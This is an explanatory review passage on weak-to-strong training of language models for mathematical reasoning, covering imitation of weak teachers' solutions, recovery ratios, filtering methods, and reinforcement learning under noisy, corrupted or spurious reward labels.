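In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor supplied only a label or a chess move. A weak model can also write out its full reasoning for a stronger model to imitate. Several research groups have tried this since 2024, in some cases with weak models already trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Their results show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a strong model can get by imitating these solutions. In the main experiments the strong model is a base model, so they test whether weak solutions can replace reinforcement learning, not whether weak labels can elicit a skill that reinforcement learning has already built.

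### Imitating a small model's reasoning

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. Its teachers came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on the MATH problem set. In the main comparison, a teacher with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote one solution to each problem in the harder levels of the MATH training set. A larger base model from the same Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, then learned to reproduce these solutions through supervised fine-tuning. The ceiling was the same larger model's score after reinforcement learning.

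Their measure, reasoning gap recovered (RGR), is the PGR with this ceiling:

RGR = (score after imitation − teacher's score) / (student's score after reinforcement learning − teacher's score)

In the main result, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model whose pretraining focused on mathematics. On MATH500, the teacher scored 59.0%, and the student scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. When the student instead imitated only the teacher's solutions that ended in the right answer, it scored 79.0%, an RGR of (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 94%. When it imitated all the teacher's solutions, it scored 71.2%, an RGR of 58%.

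The 58% is a better guide than the 94% to what weak supervision can do. The researchers needed the answer key to remove the wrong solutions, and reinforcement learning uses that same information as its reward. The 94% therefore reflects a faster way to learn from checkable answers, one that Yuan and colleagues found took a twenty-fifth of the training time. Even the 58% depends indirectly on an answer key, because the teacher learned to solve MATH problems by being rewarded for correct answers.

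### Two weaknesses of the ratio

In the headline case, the teacher and the untrained student had almost the same score, so it hardly matters which score the formula subtracts, but in other pairings it matters a great deal. The table gives MATH500 results from Yuan and colleagues, along with the share of the student's own gain, measured from the student's score before training.

| Student (before → after reinforcement learning) | Teacher (score) | Solutions imitated | Score after imitation | RGR | Share of own gain |
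|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (60.2 → 80.2) | 0.5B (32.2) | All | 52.0 | 41% | −41% |
| 7B (60.2 → 80.2) | 0.5B (32.2) | Correct only | 69.2 | 77% | 45% |
| 7B (60.2 → 80.2) | 1.5B (59.0) | All | 71.2 | 58% | 55% |
| 7B (60.2 → 80.2) | 1.5B (59.0) | Correct only | 79.0 | 94% | 94% |
| 14B (62.2 → 80.6) | 1.5B (59.0) | All | 70.2 | 52% | 43% |
| 14B (62.2 → 80.6) | 1.5B (59.0) | Correct only | 76.0 | 79% | 75% |
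| 32B (60.4 → 82.2) | 14B (80.6) | All | 83.6 | 188% | 106% |

In the first row, imitating all the solutions of the half-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. Its RGR is still positive, at 41%, because 52.0% is well above the teacher's 32.2%. Measured from the student's own starting score, the share of the gain recovered is −41%, because the student lost 8.2 points and reinforcement learning would have raised its score by 20.

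The last row has the opposite problem, a gap between teacher and ceiling that is too small to measure reliably. The 14-billion-parameter teacher scored 80.6% and the ceiling was 82.2%, a gap of 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 problems. The student beat the teacher by 3.0 points, so its RGR was 187.5%. With one attempt at each problem, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the gap in the denominator. The share of the student's own gain, 106%, is a more sensible measure here, because the student did about as well as it would have with reinforcement learning.

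A worse result can have a higher RGR. On a test of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 65.0%, while the 14-billion-parameter student reached only 60.0% after reinforcement learning. Imitating all the solutions brought the student to 57.5%, an RGR of 150%, and imitating only the correct ones brought it to 62.5%, an RGR of 50%. Both ratios are positive because all of the student's scores are below the teacher's, which makes the numerator and the denominator negative. Yuan and colleagues include the 150% in their average RGR of 53% for unfiltered imitation with this pair. The average over the other four tests is 28%.

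Small measurement differences have similar effects. For this same pair, one of the paper's tables gives a MATH500 score of 80.0% after unfiltered imitation, and another gives 78.8%. The first score implies an RGR of 79% and the second 36%, while the share of the student's own gain falls only from 97% to 90%.

That share has a weakness too, because a base model's starting score depends heavily on how researchers test it. Yuan and colleagues sampled one answer per problem from Qwen2.5-32B and measured 60.4% on MATH500. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, always took the same model's most probable next token and measured 68.6%. The two groups' scores for the model after reinforcement learning are much closer (82.2% and 81.3%), so the gain from reinforcement learning is 21.8 points in the first study and 12.7 in the second.

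A base model's score can understate its ability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14% before training, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. After imitating the small teacher's mathematics solutions, it scored 32%, while the teacher scored 26%. Much of this improvement probably came from learning to finish with an answer in the expected form.

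### What the student gets from the solutions

To find out what makes a solution worth imitating, Yuan and colleagues also used teachers that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The largest, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, is more than four times the size of the student, so using it is not weak supervision. Its unfiltered solutions brought the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to 67.2% on MATH500, while solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning brought it to 71.2%. On the AMC problems, the 32B teacher was more accurate than the 1.5B teacher (42.5% against 27.5%), but students of the 1.5B teacher did better (52.5% against 40.0%). Among the teachers without reinforcement learning, larger ones brought no meaningful improvement.

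The researchers conclude that a teacher's explicit reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy. The comparison supports this, since the smaller, less accurate teacher produced the better student. But on MATH500, the untrained teacher's solutions also raised the student's score by 7.0 points, nearly two thirds of the 11.0-point gain from the trained teacher's solutions. A large part of the benefit therefore didn't require a teacher trained with reinforcement learning.

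In another test, the students imitated only solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the scores were as follows:

| Student | Teacher | Before training | All solutions | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Training on wrong solutions alone produced most of the gain in all three pairs. Yuan and colleagues write that wrong solutions even worked better than the unfiltered set for the smallest student, but their table shows 43.77% for wrong solutions and 45.57% for the unfiltered set. The text also gives 53.53% for the 14-billion-parameter student trained on correct solutions, while the table gives 53.18%. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding.

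A solution can fail at the last step and still contain good reasoning, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences of one to ten subsets of {1, 2, …, 10} in which each subset contains the one before it. In a sequence of *n* subsets, each element can first appear in any of the *n* subsets or in none, which gives (*n* + 1)^10 sequences and a total of 2^10 + 3^10 + … + 11^10. The small teacher found this sum but mistook the last digit of 5^10 for 0, so it answered 0 instead of 5. The untrained student assumed three possibilities for each element regardless of the sequence's length, and answered 9. After training on the teacher's solutions, the student used the teacher's method and got the arithmetic right.

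The trained student's answer to this problem was also three times as long as the untrained student's (984 tokens against 307). On the AMC problems, students of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher wrote longer answers on average than the same models did after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student's answers averaged about 600 tokens before training, 1,120 after reinforcement learning and 1,370 after imitation. Imitation thus led to scores similar to those from reinforcement learning, but not to the same behavior.

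### Sorting good solutions from bad ones

Filtering by the true answers raised the headline student's score by almost eight points. On a task that nobody can check, a developer would need another way to sort the solutions. Yang, Ma and Liu had already tried one in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024). Their student was Llama2-70b, and their three teachers had 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their ceiling was the student fine-tuned on correct solutions, so the experiment involved no outcome-based reinforcement learning.

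Plain imitation did poorly. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the three teachers produced PGRs of 22%, 8% and 15%. On the harder MATH problems, the figures were 10%, −26% and 19%. The negative figure is for Gemma-2b, which scored 11.6% on MATH, while its student scored 10.0%. These students and teachers differ in many ways from those of Yuan and colleagues, so no single cause explains the contrast with the 58% above. The teacher's accuracy is probably one factor. Gemma-2b solved only 25% of the GSM8K problems, and in the later experiment the half-billion-parameter teacher, which solved 32% of MATH500, also harmed its student when the student imitated all of its solutions.

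Yang and colleagues had the strong model answer each training question with four of the weak teacher's solutions in its prompt as examples. They kept both models' solutions to a question only if the final answers matched. Two models that reason differently are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number, so agreement is evidence of correctness. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, 88% of the GSM8K solutions that passed this filter had the right answer. On GSM8K, the researchers then filtered and trained a second time. The best resulting students had PGRs of 71% to 79% on GSM8K and 29% to 72% on MATH.

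In a separate analysis, the researchers filtered by the true answers instead. After one round on GSM8K with Gemma-2b, students scored 29.0% with no filter, 42.9% with the agreement filter and 46.4% with the true answers. The agreement filter therefore gave about four fifths of the benefit of an answer key. This suggests that Yuan and colleagues' students could have improved on their unfiltered results without a key. But the method needs a student that is already right fairly often. On MATH, where Llama2-70b was weak, fewer than half of the selected solutions were correct.

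Before any fine-tuning, Llama2-70b solved 18% of the GSM8K problems with no examples in its prompt and 56% with four unchecked solutions from Gemma-2b. Fine-tuning it on all 7,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions brought it to only 29%. A few bad examples were enough to show the model the task and the form of an answer, but fine-tuning on thousands taught it to make Gemma-2b's mistakes.

These figures also show that the recovered share of the student's possible gain should be calculated from a starting score measured with a good prompt. The PGRs imply a ceiling of about 72%. With that ceiling, plain imitation recovered 20% of the possible gain if the starting score is 18%, but −177% if it is 56%.

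A second stage of training used the teacher's errors. The student sampled ten answers to each question. If at least six agreed, it treated the majority answer as correct and was trained to prefer solutions that reached it over ones that did not, with one solution in each pair coming from the weak teacher. This raised the GSM8K score of a student taught by Gemma-2b from 56.0% to as much as 64.5%. On MATH, one training objective improved the results slightly and another made them worse. On the hardest MATH problems, the improved students beat the model fine-tuned on correct solutions, so that model's score was not an upper limit on what the student could do. Yang and colleagues saw little meaning in comparing PGRs across teachers and relied on accuracy instead. Mistral-7b produced the best GSM8K student in the first stage but the lowest PGR, because it was the strongest teacher and left the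 smallest gap to recover.

In interactive tasks, the environment can separate a weak model's good attempts from its bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three simulated environments, in which an agent shops online, performs school science experiments or does household chores. The weak agent, Llama2-7B, first learned from expert demonstrations and then tried each task several times. The environment scored every attempt between 0 and 1. The researchers merged the attempts into a tree, in which attempts that began with the same actions shared a path until the agent chose differently. If one branch led to the right product and the other to a wrong one, the split showed which decision had changed the outcome.

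They trained the stronger agent, Llama2-13B, in two ways. In the first, it learned to prefer the better branch at each split. In the second, a search procedure assembled the most promising path through the tree and the agent imitated that path. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Agent | Shopping | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong agent, imitating experts | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
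| Strong agent, learning from branches | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong agent, imitating assembled paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

For the assembled paths, these scores give PGRs of 88%, 108% and 89%. In their text, Ye and colleagues report a maximum gain of 4.3% over the weak agent from the branch method and a recovery of up to 39.4%, but neither figure matches their table. The ceiling model was trained to prefer expert demonstrations to its own attempts, so these PGRs do not compare weak supervision with outcome-based reinforcement learning.

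The weak agent helped mainly by exploring. It produced a variety of attempts, and the true scores identified the good ones, much as the answer key did for the filtered mathematics solutions. With Llama3-8B as the strong agent, attempts from Llama2-7B raised the average shopping score from 60.8 to 63.7, and attempts from Llama2-13B, a better explorer, raised it to 65.3. If the weak agent had also had to score the attempts, its mistakes could have entered at that stage too, as they can when weak labels serve as rewards.

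### Passing on only the change

A teacher's solution mixes what reinforcement learning taught it with all its other habits and errors. A second family of methods tries to separate the two by comparing the small model before and after its training and passing on only the difference. Ouyang and colleagues do this while the large model is writing, without changing its weights. At every token, they add the small model's change to the large model's scores:

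large model's adjusted scores = large base model's scores + λ × (small trained model's scores − small base model's scores)

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and they used λ = 1. Suppose the large model is choosing between "so" and "but", and its score for "but" is 1 lower than its score for "so", which gives "but" a 27% chance. If reinforcement learning raised the small model's score for "but" by 2 relative to "so", the adjusted score for "but" is 1 above the score for "so", and its chance rises to 73%.

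Their recovery rate is the share of the large model's own gain from reinforcement learning that the borrowed change reproduces. With Qwen2.5-32B as the large model, the change from a 14-billion-parameter model raised the MATH500 score from 68.6% to 80.7%, compared with 81.3% when the large model itself was trained by reinforcement learning. This 95% recovery needed no answer key beyond the one used to train the smaller model. The change from a 7-billion-parameter model recovered 82%. On the much harder AIME 2024, the changes from the 14- and 7-billion-parameter models recovered only 62% and 54%, respectively.

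Ouyang and colleagues also took 50 solutions written by the large model after reinforcement learning and checked, at each position, whether the base model would have chosen the same next token. It did so more than 95% of the time, and the exceptions were mostly places where the trained model checked a step, went back or tried another approach. They conclude that reinforcement learning activates abilities already present in the base model. The result fits that view but supports it less strongly than the 95% figure suggests, because the base model was given the trained model's text up to each point, which makes most next tokens easy to predict. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a 95% match still leaves 50 places where the base model would have chosen a different token, and solving the problem may depend on one of them.

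Later methods build the same kind of change into the large model's weights. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three, all from 2026. Direct-OPD uses the change in the small model's probabilities as a reward for the large model's own attempts. W2S-OPD adds the change to the large model's scores and trains the large model to match the result. OPRD uses the change to adjust the size of the updates during ordinary reinforcement learning. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that stores what one model learned in a small set of added parameters, which researchers can attach to another model and train further.

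Allspark leaves the strong model unchanged and lets a small, weak model write parts of its reasoning. During training, the weak model and a frozen copy of it take turns extending a chain of thought, and the frozen copy gives the answer. Reinforcement learning updates only the unfrozen model, which learns to write passages that help a partner rather than to solve the problem alone, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then replace the frozen copy with a stronger model.

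The difference appeared when Qwen3-4B was the strong model and the weak model had 1.7 billion parameters. The strong model solved 96.9% of 128 mathematics problems alone, 93.0% with an untrained weak partner, 89.8% with a partner that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.1% with the specially trained partner. On logical reasoning questions, the specially trained partner raised the score from 81.2% to 82.8%, while the other two lowered it slightly. The samples were small, with one answer per question, and the researchers had used the same questions to choose which version of the weak model to keep.

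Larger models gained more. On 96 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 training set, a specially trained partner raised the accuracy of the model Inkling by 3.5 points, from 78.1% to 81.6%, and that of Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points. Part of Kimi's gain may come from a difference in procedure, because the combined system was explicitly asked to answer once the reasoning ended, while Kimi alone had to move on to its answer unprompted. Liang and colleagues did not train the strong models by reinforcement learning for comparison, so a recovery ratio cannot be calculated from these figures.

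### Latent ability or a passed-on skill

High recovery has two possible explanations. The base model may already have had the ability, so that the weak solutions only had to teach it to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer. Or the teacher may have learned something from its own rewards and passed it on to the student. Yuan and colleagues assert both, writing that weak solutions unlock the student's "latent reasoning circuits" and elsewhere that their method lets a student acquire knowledge beyond what the base model had. They sampled only one answer per problem, so their results can't distinguish a new skill from more reliable use of an old one.

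For MATH, the first explanation is more likely. When Yue and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the base model solved 96% of MATH500 at least once. The student could therefore probably solve nearly all the problems behind the headline figure, at least occasionally, before it saw the teacher's work. By the standard set out earlier, this is a pretrained skill that became more reliable. The other results also support this explanation, because training on solutions with wrong answers still produced most of the gain, as did training on solutions from a teacher without reinforcement learning.

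*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning itself, using a simplified mathematical model. In it, training eliminates some of the base model's strategies and, in a limiting case, leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. In that case, if a base model uses one valid strategy and one invalid strategy 10% of the time each, and training eliminates all the others, the trained model uses each of the two 50% of the time. A strategy that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward. If real training works like this, a weak teacher could match its effect by steering the student away from the strategies that training would have eliminated, without showing it any new ones.

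The second explanation still has some support. Reinforcement learning made the small teachers more useful, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it produced better students than a model 21 times its size trained without it. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model's solutions, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a student could solve, so imitation can pass on new methods. In the subset problem, the teacher supplied an idea missing from the student's one recorded attempt before training, though further attempts might have included it.

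A student can outperform its teacher by 20 points and still have learned its skill from that teacher, because knowing a method is separate from being able to carry it out. If a teacher knows a five-step method and gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves 59% of the problems. A student that learns the method from this teacher, but can already get each step right 97% of the time, would solve 86%.

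What the teacher could pass on also depends on what it had gained from reinforcement learning. The larger Qwen2.5 models probably learned in pretraining most of what the smaller ones did, since they come from the same family. If reinforcement learning only made the teacher's existing methods more reliable, the teacher's solutions would contain few methods new to the student. The Allspark result fits this. Qwen3-4B already solved almost all the problems, and it did worse when a weaker model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote part of its reasoning.

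The two explanations predict different results on problems that the base student never solves in many attempts under its best prompts. If the solutions only draw out latent ability, imitation should help little on these problems, and reinforcement learning should matter mainly for the form of the teacher's reasoning. If the teacher passes on a skill, the student should begin to solve them, but only when the teacher learned the method in its own training. A 94% recovery averaged over all of MATH500 is almost no evidence about these cases, because so few of its problems are of this kind.

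## What happens when the reward itself comes from weak labels?

A student that imitates a weak teacher copies the teacher's reasoning, including its mistakes. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the student writes its own solutions without seeing the teacher's reasoning, and the weak label only determines which solutions earn a reward. A wrong label still rewards solutions that end in the same wrong answer.

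### How a wrong label affects training

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, the weak label is 15, and the student makes eight attempts. If none of them ends in 15, they all get a reward of 0 and the problem has no effect on training. If two end in 15, training makes those two more likely and any correct attempts less likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label "active" if the student produces that answer and "inactive" if it doesn't. The harm a weak supervisor does therefore depends on how many mistakes it makes and on which of them the student also makes.

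A checker can also make errors at random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe such errors with two rates: the share of wrong attempts that the checker rewards (false positives) and the share of correct attempts that it rejects (false negatives). The difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong attempts is then

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

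If a checker rewards 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 30% of correct ones, correct attempts earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference, J, is 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also its end point. According to Gupta and Joshi, in theory the student still learns while J is positive, though more slowly. It drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative.

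In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%, so the noisy rewards produced 95% of that gain. But Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same base model, so part of the rise from 4.8% probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, at a higher J of 0.4, so tolerance of noise depends on something in the student that the formula leaves out.

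### Scarce data, corrupted labels and self-generated rewards

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues proposed that the missing factor is what the student learned in pretraining. They compared Qwen2.5 base models, some of which had an extra trillion tokens of mathematical pretraining, with instruction-tuned Llama models. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They chose three subjects based on how much of each the pretraining data probably contained: mathematics (a lot), science (a moderate amount) and two computer-generated graph tasks (little). One of the graph tasks is to find the largest connected region of a grid.

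For each problem, they first drew 16 answers from the student and kept the problem only if between 1 and 15 were correct. They then trained the students under three kinds of weak supervision. Some runs used as few as eight problems with correct labels. Others used a larger set in which a chosen fraction of the labels was wrong. To corrupt a label, they sampled 96 answers from the student and replaced the true answer with the most frequent wrong answer in the sample. The remaining runs used no labels and took the reward from the student's own outputs.

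With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, most students did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted, but their results on graph problems deteriorated from 50%. Llama's results in mathematics and science also deteriorated from 50%. Llama earned nearly the same training reward in mathematics at every level of corruption, so it learned the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones.

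A simple calculation suggests how a student can learn when most labels are wrong. Suppose it answers correctly in half its attempts and makes its most common mistake in 10% of them, and that corrupted labels reward that mistake. A correct attempt then earns 0.5 more than the average under a correct label and 0.1 less under a corrupted one. With 70% of the labels corrupted, correct attempts still earn 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.08, more than the average. If the common mistake accounts for 30% of attempts, they earn 0.06 less. The mistakes get a larger boost on the problems where they are rewarded, but they probably differ between problems, whereas sound reasoning helps on all of them.

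### Reward saturation and faithful reasoning

Rahman and colleagues explain the contrast by how quickly a student's training reward approaches its maximum. They define the saturation step as the first update at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. They argue that a student that reaches this step quickly has memorized the answers, while one that reaches it slowly is learning something it can use on other problems. The table shows the runs with eight correctly labeled training problems and their gains on MATH500 by the saturation step.

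| Student | Subject of the eight problems | Saturation step | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graphs | 150 | 21.0 |
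| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graphs | 29 | 9.1 |

Llama saturated much sooner than Qwen in every subject. Saturation speed explains less of the difference between subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 150 steps to saturate on graph problems and Qwen2.5-1.5B took 161 in science, yet the researchers report that Qwen models tolerated far more corruption in science than on graphs.

The last column raises doubts about what the students learned. Eight science problems improved the Qwen models' mathematics about as much as eight mathematics problems did, and eight graph problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points. (For Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on mathematics, a fuller table in the same paper gives 42.6 points instead of 32.1.) Rahman and colleagues attribute these gains across subjects to transfer of general reasoning patterns. Another possible explanation is that the base models learned to finish their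 solutions and put the answer in the required box, which any subject can teach. The researchers used instruction-tuned Llama models because the Llama base models did not reliably follow the format. Qwen may therefore have improved more than Llama partly because it had more to gain from learning the format.

Repeated sampling supports this in one case. With mathematics training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH500 with one attempt per problem but only 2.6 points with 16, so it could already solve nearly all of those problems on some attempts. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B still gained 13.2 points with 16 attempts, so format and reliability may not explain all of its gain.

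The second part of their explanation is reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. They used OpenAI's o3 to label each response as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them, which fits the idea that Llama had memorized them. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration does not explain Llama's failure.

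In science, however, nearly all the models' reasoning was faithful, and on graph problems Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful reasoning. The variety of strategies, measured only among faithful responses, matched the results in all three subjects. Rahman and colleagues calculated it from 16 responses to each of eight problems per subject. Neither faithfulness nor variety alone separated the models in every subject, so the combined measure still needs to be tested on models that weren't used to select it.

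Rewards from the student's own outputs did worst. Under majority voting, the student answers a problem 16 times and the most common answer serves as the label. Only the mathematics-specialized Qwen models improved steadily this way. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while, then collapsed into giving the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. For example, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Rewarding self-certainty, the student's confidence in each next token, led to collapse in every setting.

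*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that self-generated rewards in general reinforce any error the student makes consistently. It instead takes the reward from a model of a different family, whose errors are less likely to coincide with the student's.

### Restoring learning in Llama

To test whether preparation causes the difference, Rahman and colleagues tried to improve Llama-3.2-3B, which had failed most consistently. They pretrained one copy of the base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and left a second copy unchanged. They then used supervised fine-tuning on each copy with 43,500 mathematics problems, paired with either long reasoning traces or final solutions only. Finally, they trained the resulting models with reinforcement learning under each kind of weak supervision: eight problems, majority voting, or 70% corrupted labels.

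The copy with both further pretraining and reasoning traces did best in all three settings and on every test the researchers highlight. It also gave the most faithful reasoning. The ordinary instruction-tuned model did not improve or got worse. With scarce data or majority voting, reasoning traces brought substantial gains, and further pretraining increased them.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning traces is necessary and that pretraining amplifies its effect. But their results with corrupted labels suggest that pretraining matters more. Neither kind of fine-tuning led to meaningful improvement without the extra pretraining on mathematics, but with it, even the copy fine-tuned on final solutions made modest gains.

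This is good evidence that preparation before reinforcement learning can determine whether weak rewards work. It doesn't favor either interpretation of weak-to-strong training, because the extra text and the reasoning traces gave Llama more demonstrations of mathematics and probably a better representation of it. The preparation also required an answer key, since the researchers kept only traces with correct final answers.

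### Low exposure is different from an RL-built skill

The graph tasks look like the nearest thing in this study to a skill learned without human examples, but pretraining had already taught that skill, though poorly. A student had to solve every training problem at least once in 16 attempts, a success rate of about 6%, whereas a skill built by RL should not appear in a thousand or more samples from the base model. The smaller models solved no graph problems in 16 attempts, so they might have been candidates for acquiring a new skill, but the researchers excluded them because they would have had no successes to learn from.

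The graph experiments differed from those in mathematics and science in more than exposure. They used larger models than the main experiments in those subjects, and a different kind of checker. The experiments on scarce data also had fewer usable graph problems (882 for Qwen and 256 for Llama, against 2,048 in the other subjects). Difficulty may matter too, so isolating exposure would require familiar and unfamiliar tasks that the same student solves equally often before training.

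The corrupted labels also differ from those of a weaker supervisor. At first, every corrupted label rewards an answer the student gives, because the label is the student's most frequent wrong answer. A weaker model would make some mistakes that the student never makes, and these would do little harm. But a weaker model's mistakes would also cluster on difficult problems, whereas Rahman and colleagues chose the problems to corrupt at random. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the damage from real weak labels. PGR can't be calculated because there is no supervisor to score, so the results with corrupted labels appear only as curves.

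### Gains from rewards without information

The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, had already raised doubts about whether Qwen's gains depend on the labels. The team rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model gained 21.4 points, or 74% of the 29.1 points it gained with correct rewards. A weak supervisor would have to beat that percentage before anyone could credit its labels with the improvement.

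Shao and colleagues also reported gains of up to 24 points on MATH500 from labels that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those labels with GPT-5 models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection. They removed 16.4% of the examples because the "wrong" answer was correct. Some of these problems had several valid answers, and for others the original checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

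After this cleaning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 when trained on wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, and it did no better than when rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The student trained on wrong labels beat the base model with one attempt per problem but fell below it with several. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. This is consistent with the gains from random rewards, because a random number rewards only attempts that happen to match it, while a random reward is equally likely to go to any attempt.

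The results for partly wrong labels are closer to those of Rahman and colleagues. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with all of them wrong, so a student could lose several points to noise and still keep most of its gain. The cleaning also matters for the 70% figure, because Rahman and colleagues, much like Shao and colleagues, took their corrupted labels from answers that a checker had rejected. If 16.4% of those answers were correct, then at 70% nominal corruption about 59% of the labels would be wrong.

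Researchers have several explanations for why a reward without information helps. One is that the model learns the answer format. Another involves clipping, a rule in many training algorithms that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. A model that concentrates on answers it already found likely can become more accurate if those answers are mostly right. Clipping probably doesn't explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, because they made only one update per batch of attempts, and clipping has little effect in that setup.

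A third explanation is that the model had memorized benchmark answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes such gains to memorization, after finding that training on incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen3-8B but left Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B at a low level. It tested for memorization by checking whether a model could complete a problem after seeing only the beginning. The signs were weaker in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so memorization may explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains better than Qwen3-8B's. To the extent that it does explain them, it would be the most direct form of pretraining leakage, because the test answers themselves would have been in the training data.

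*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that the cause lies in the student. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from mid-training, a later stage on more selective data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the difference in their outcomes must have come from the checkpoints. A student's response to weak rewards can therefore depend on its earlier training even when the rewards carry no information.

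### A weaker model as the supervisor

*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real weak supervision. The method finds problems that a student keeps failing during reinforcement learning, has a language model write new problems on the same concepts, and continues training on those. A strong model usually supplies the answers to these problems, but in one experiment they came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which the researchers describe as a weak teacher. The student was Qwen2.5-7B after an initial round of reinforcement learning.

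The scores show that the teacher was weaker on only two of the nine tests:

| Test | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's lead | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| Prealgebra | 88.2 | 87.7 | 90.5 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| Algebra | 95.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | +1.7 | +3.9 |
| Intermediate algebra | 64.3 | 58.7 | 64.4 | +5.6 | +5.7 |
| Number theory | 93.0 | 86.4 | 95.1 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
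| Precalculus | 71.2 | 63.2 | 74.6 | +8.0 | +11.4 |
| Counting and probability | 81.4 | 71.2 | 80.4 | +10.2 | +9.2 |
| Geometry | 63.0 | 66.8 | 67.5 | −3.8 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | −6.6 | +3.7 |

The student gained most where the teacher was well ahead of it and least in geometry, where the teacher was behind. Most of the improvement therefore looks like ordinary learning from a better teacher. AIME 2024 is the exception, because the student gained 3.7 points there even though the teacher scored only about half as much as the student.

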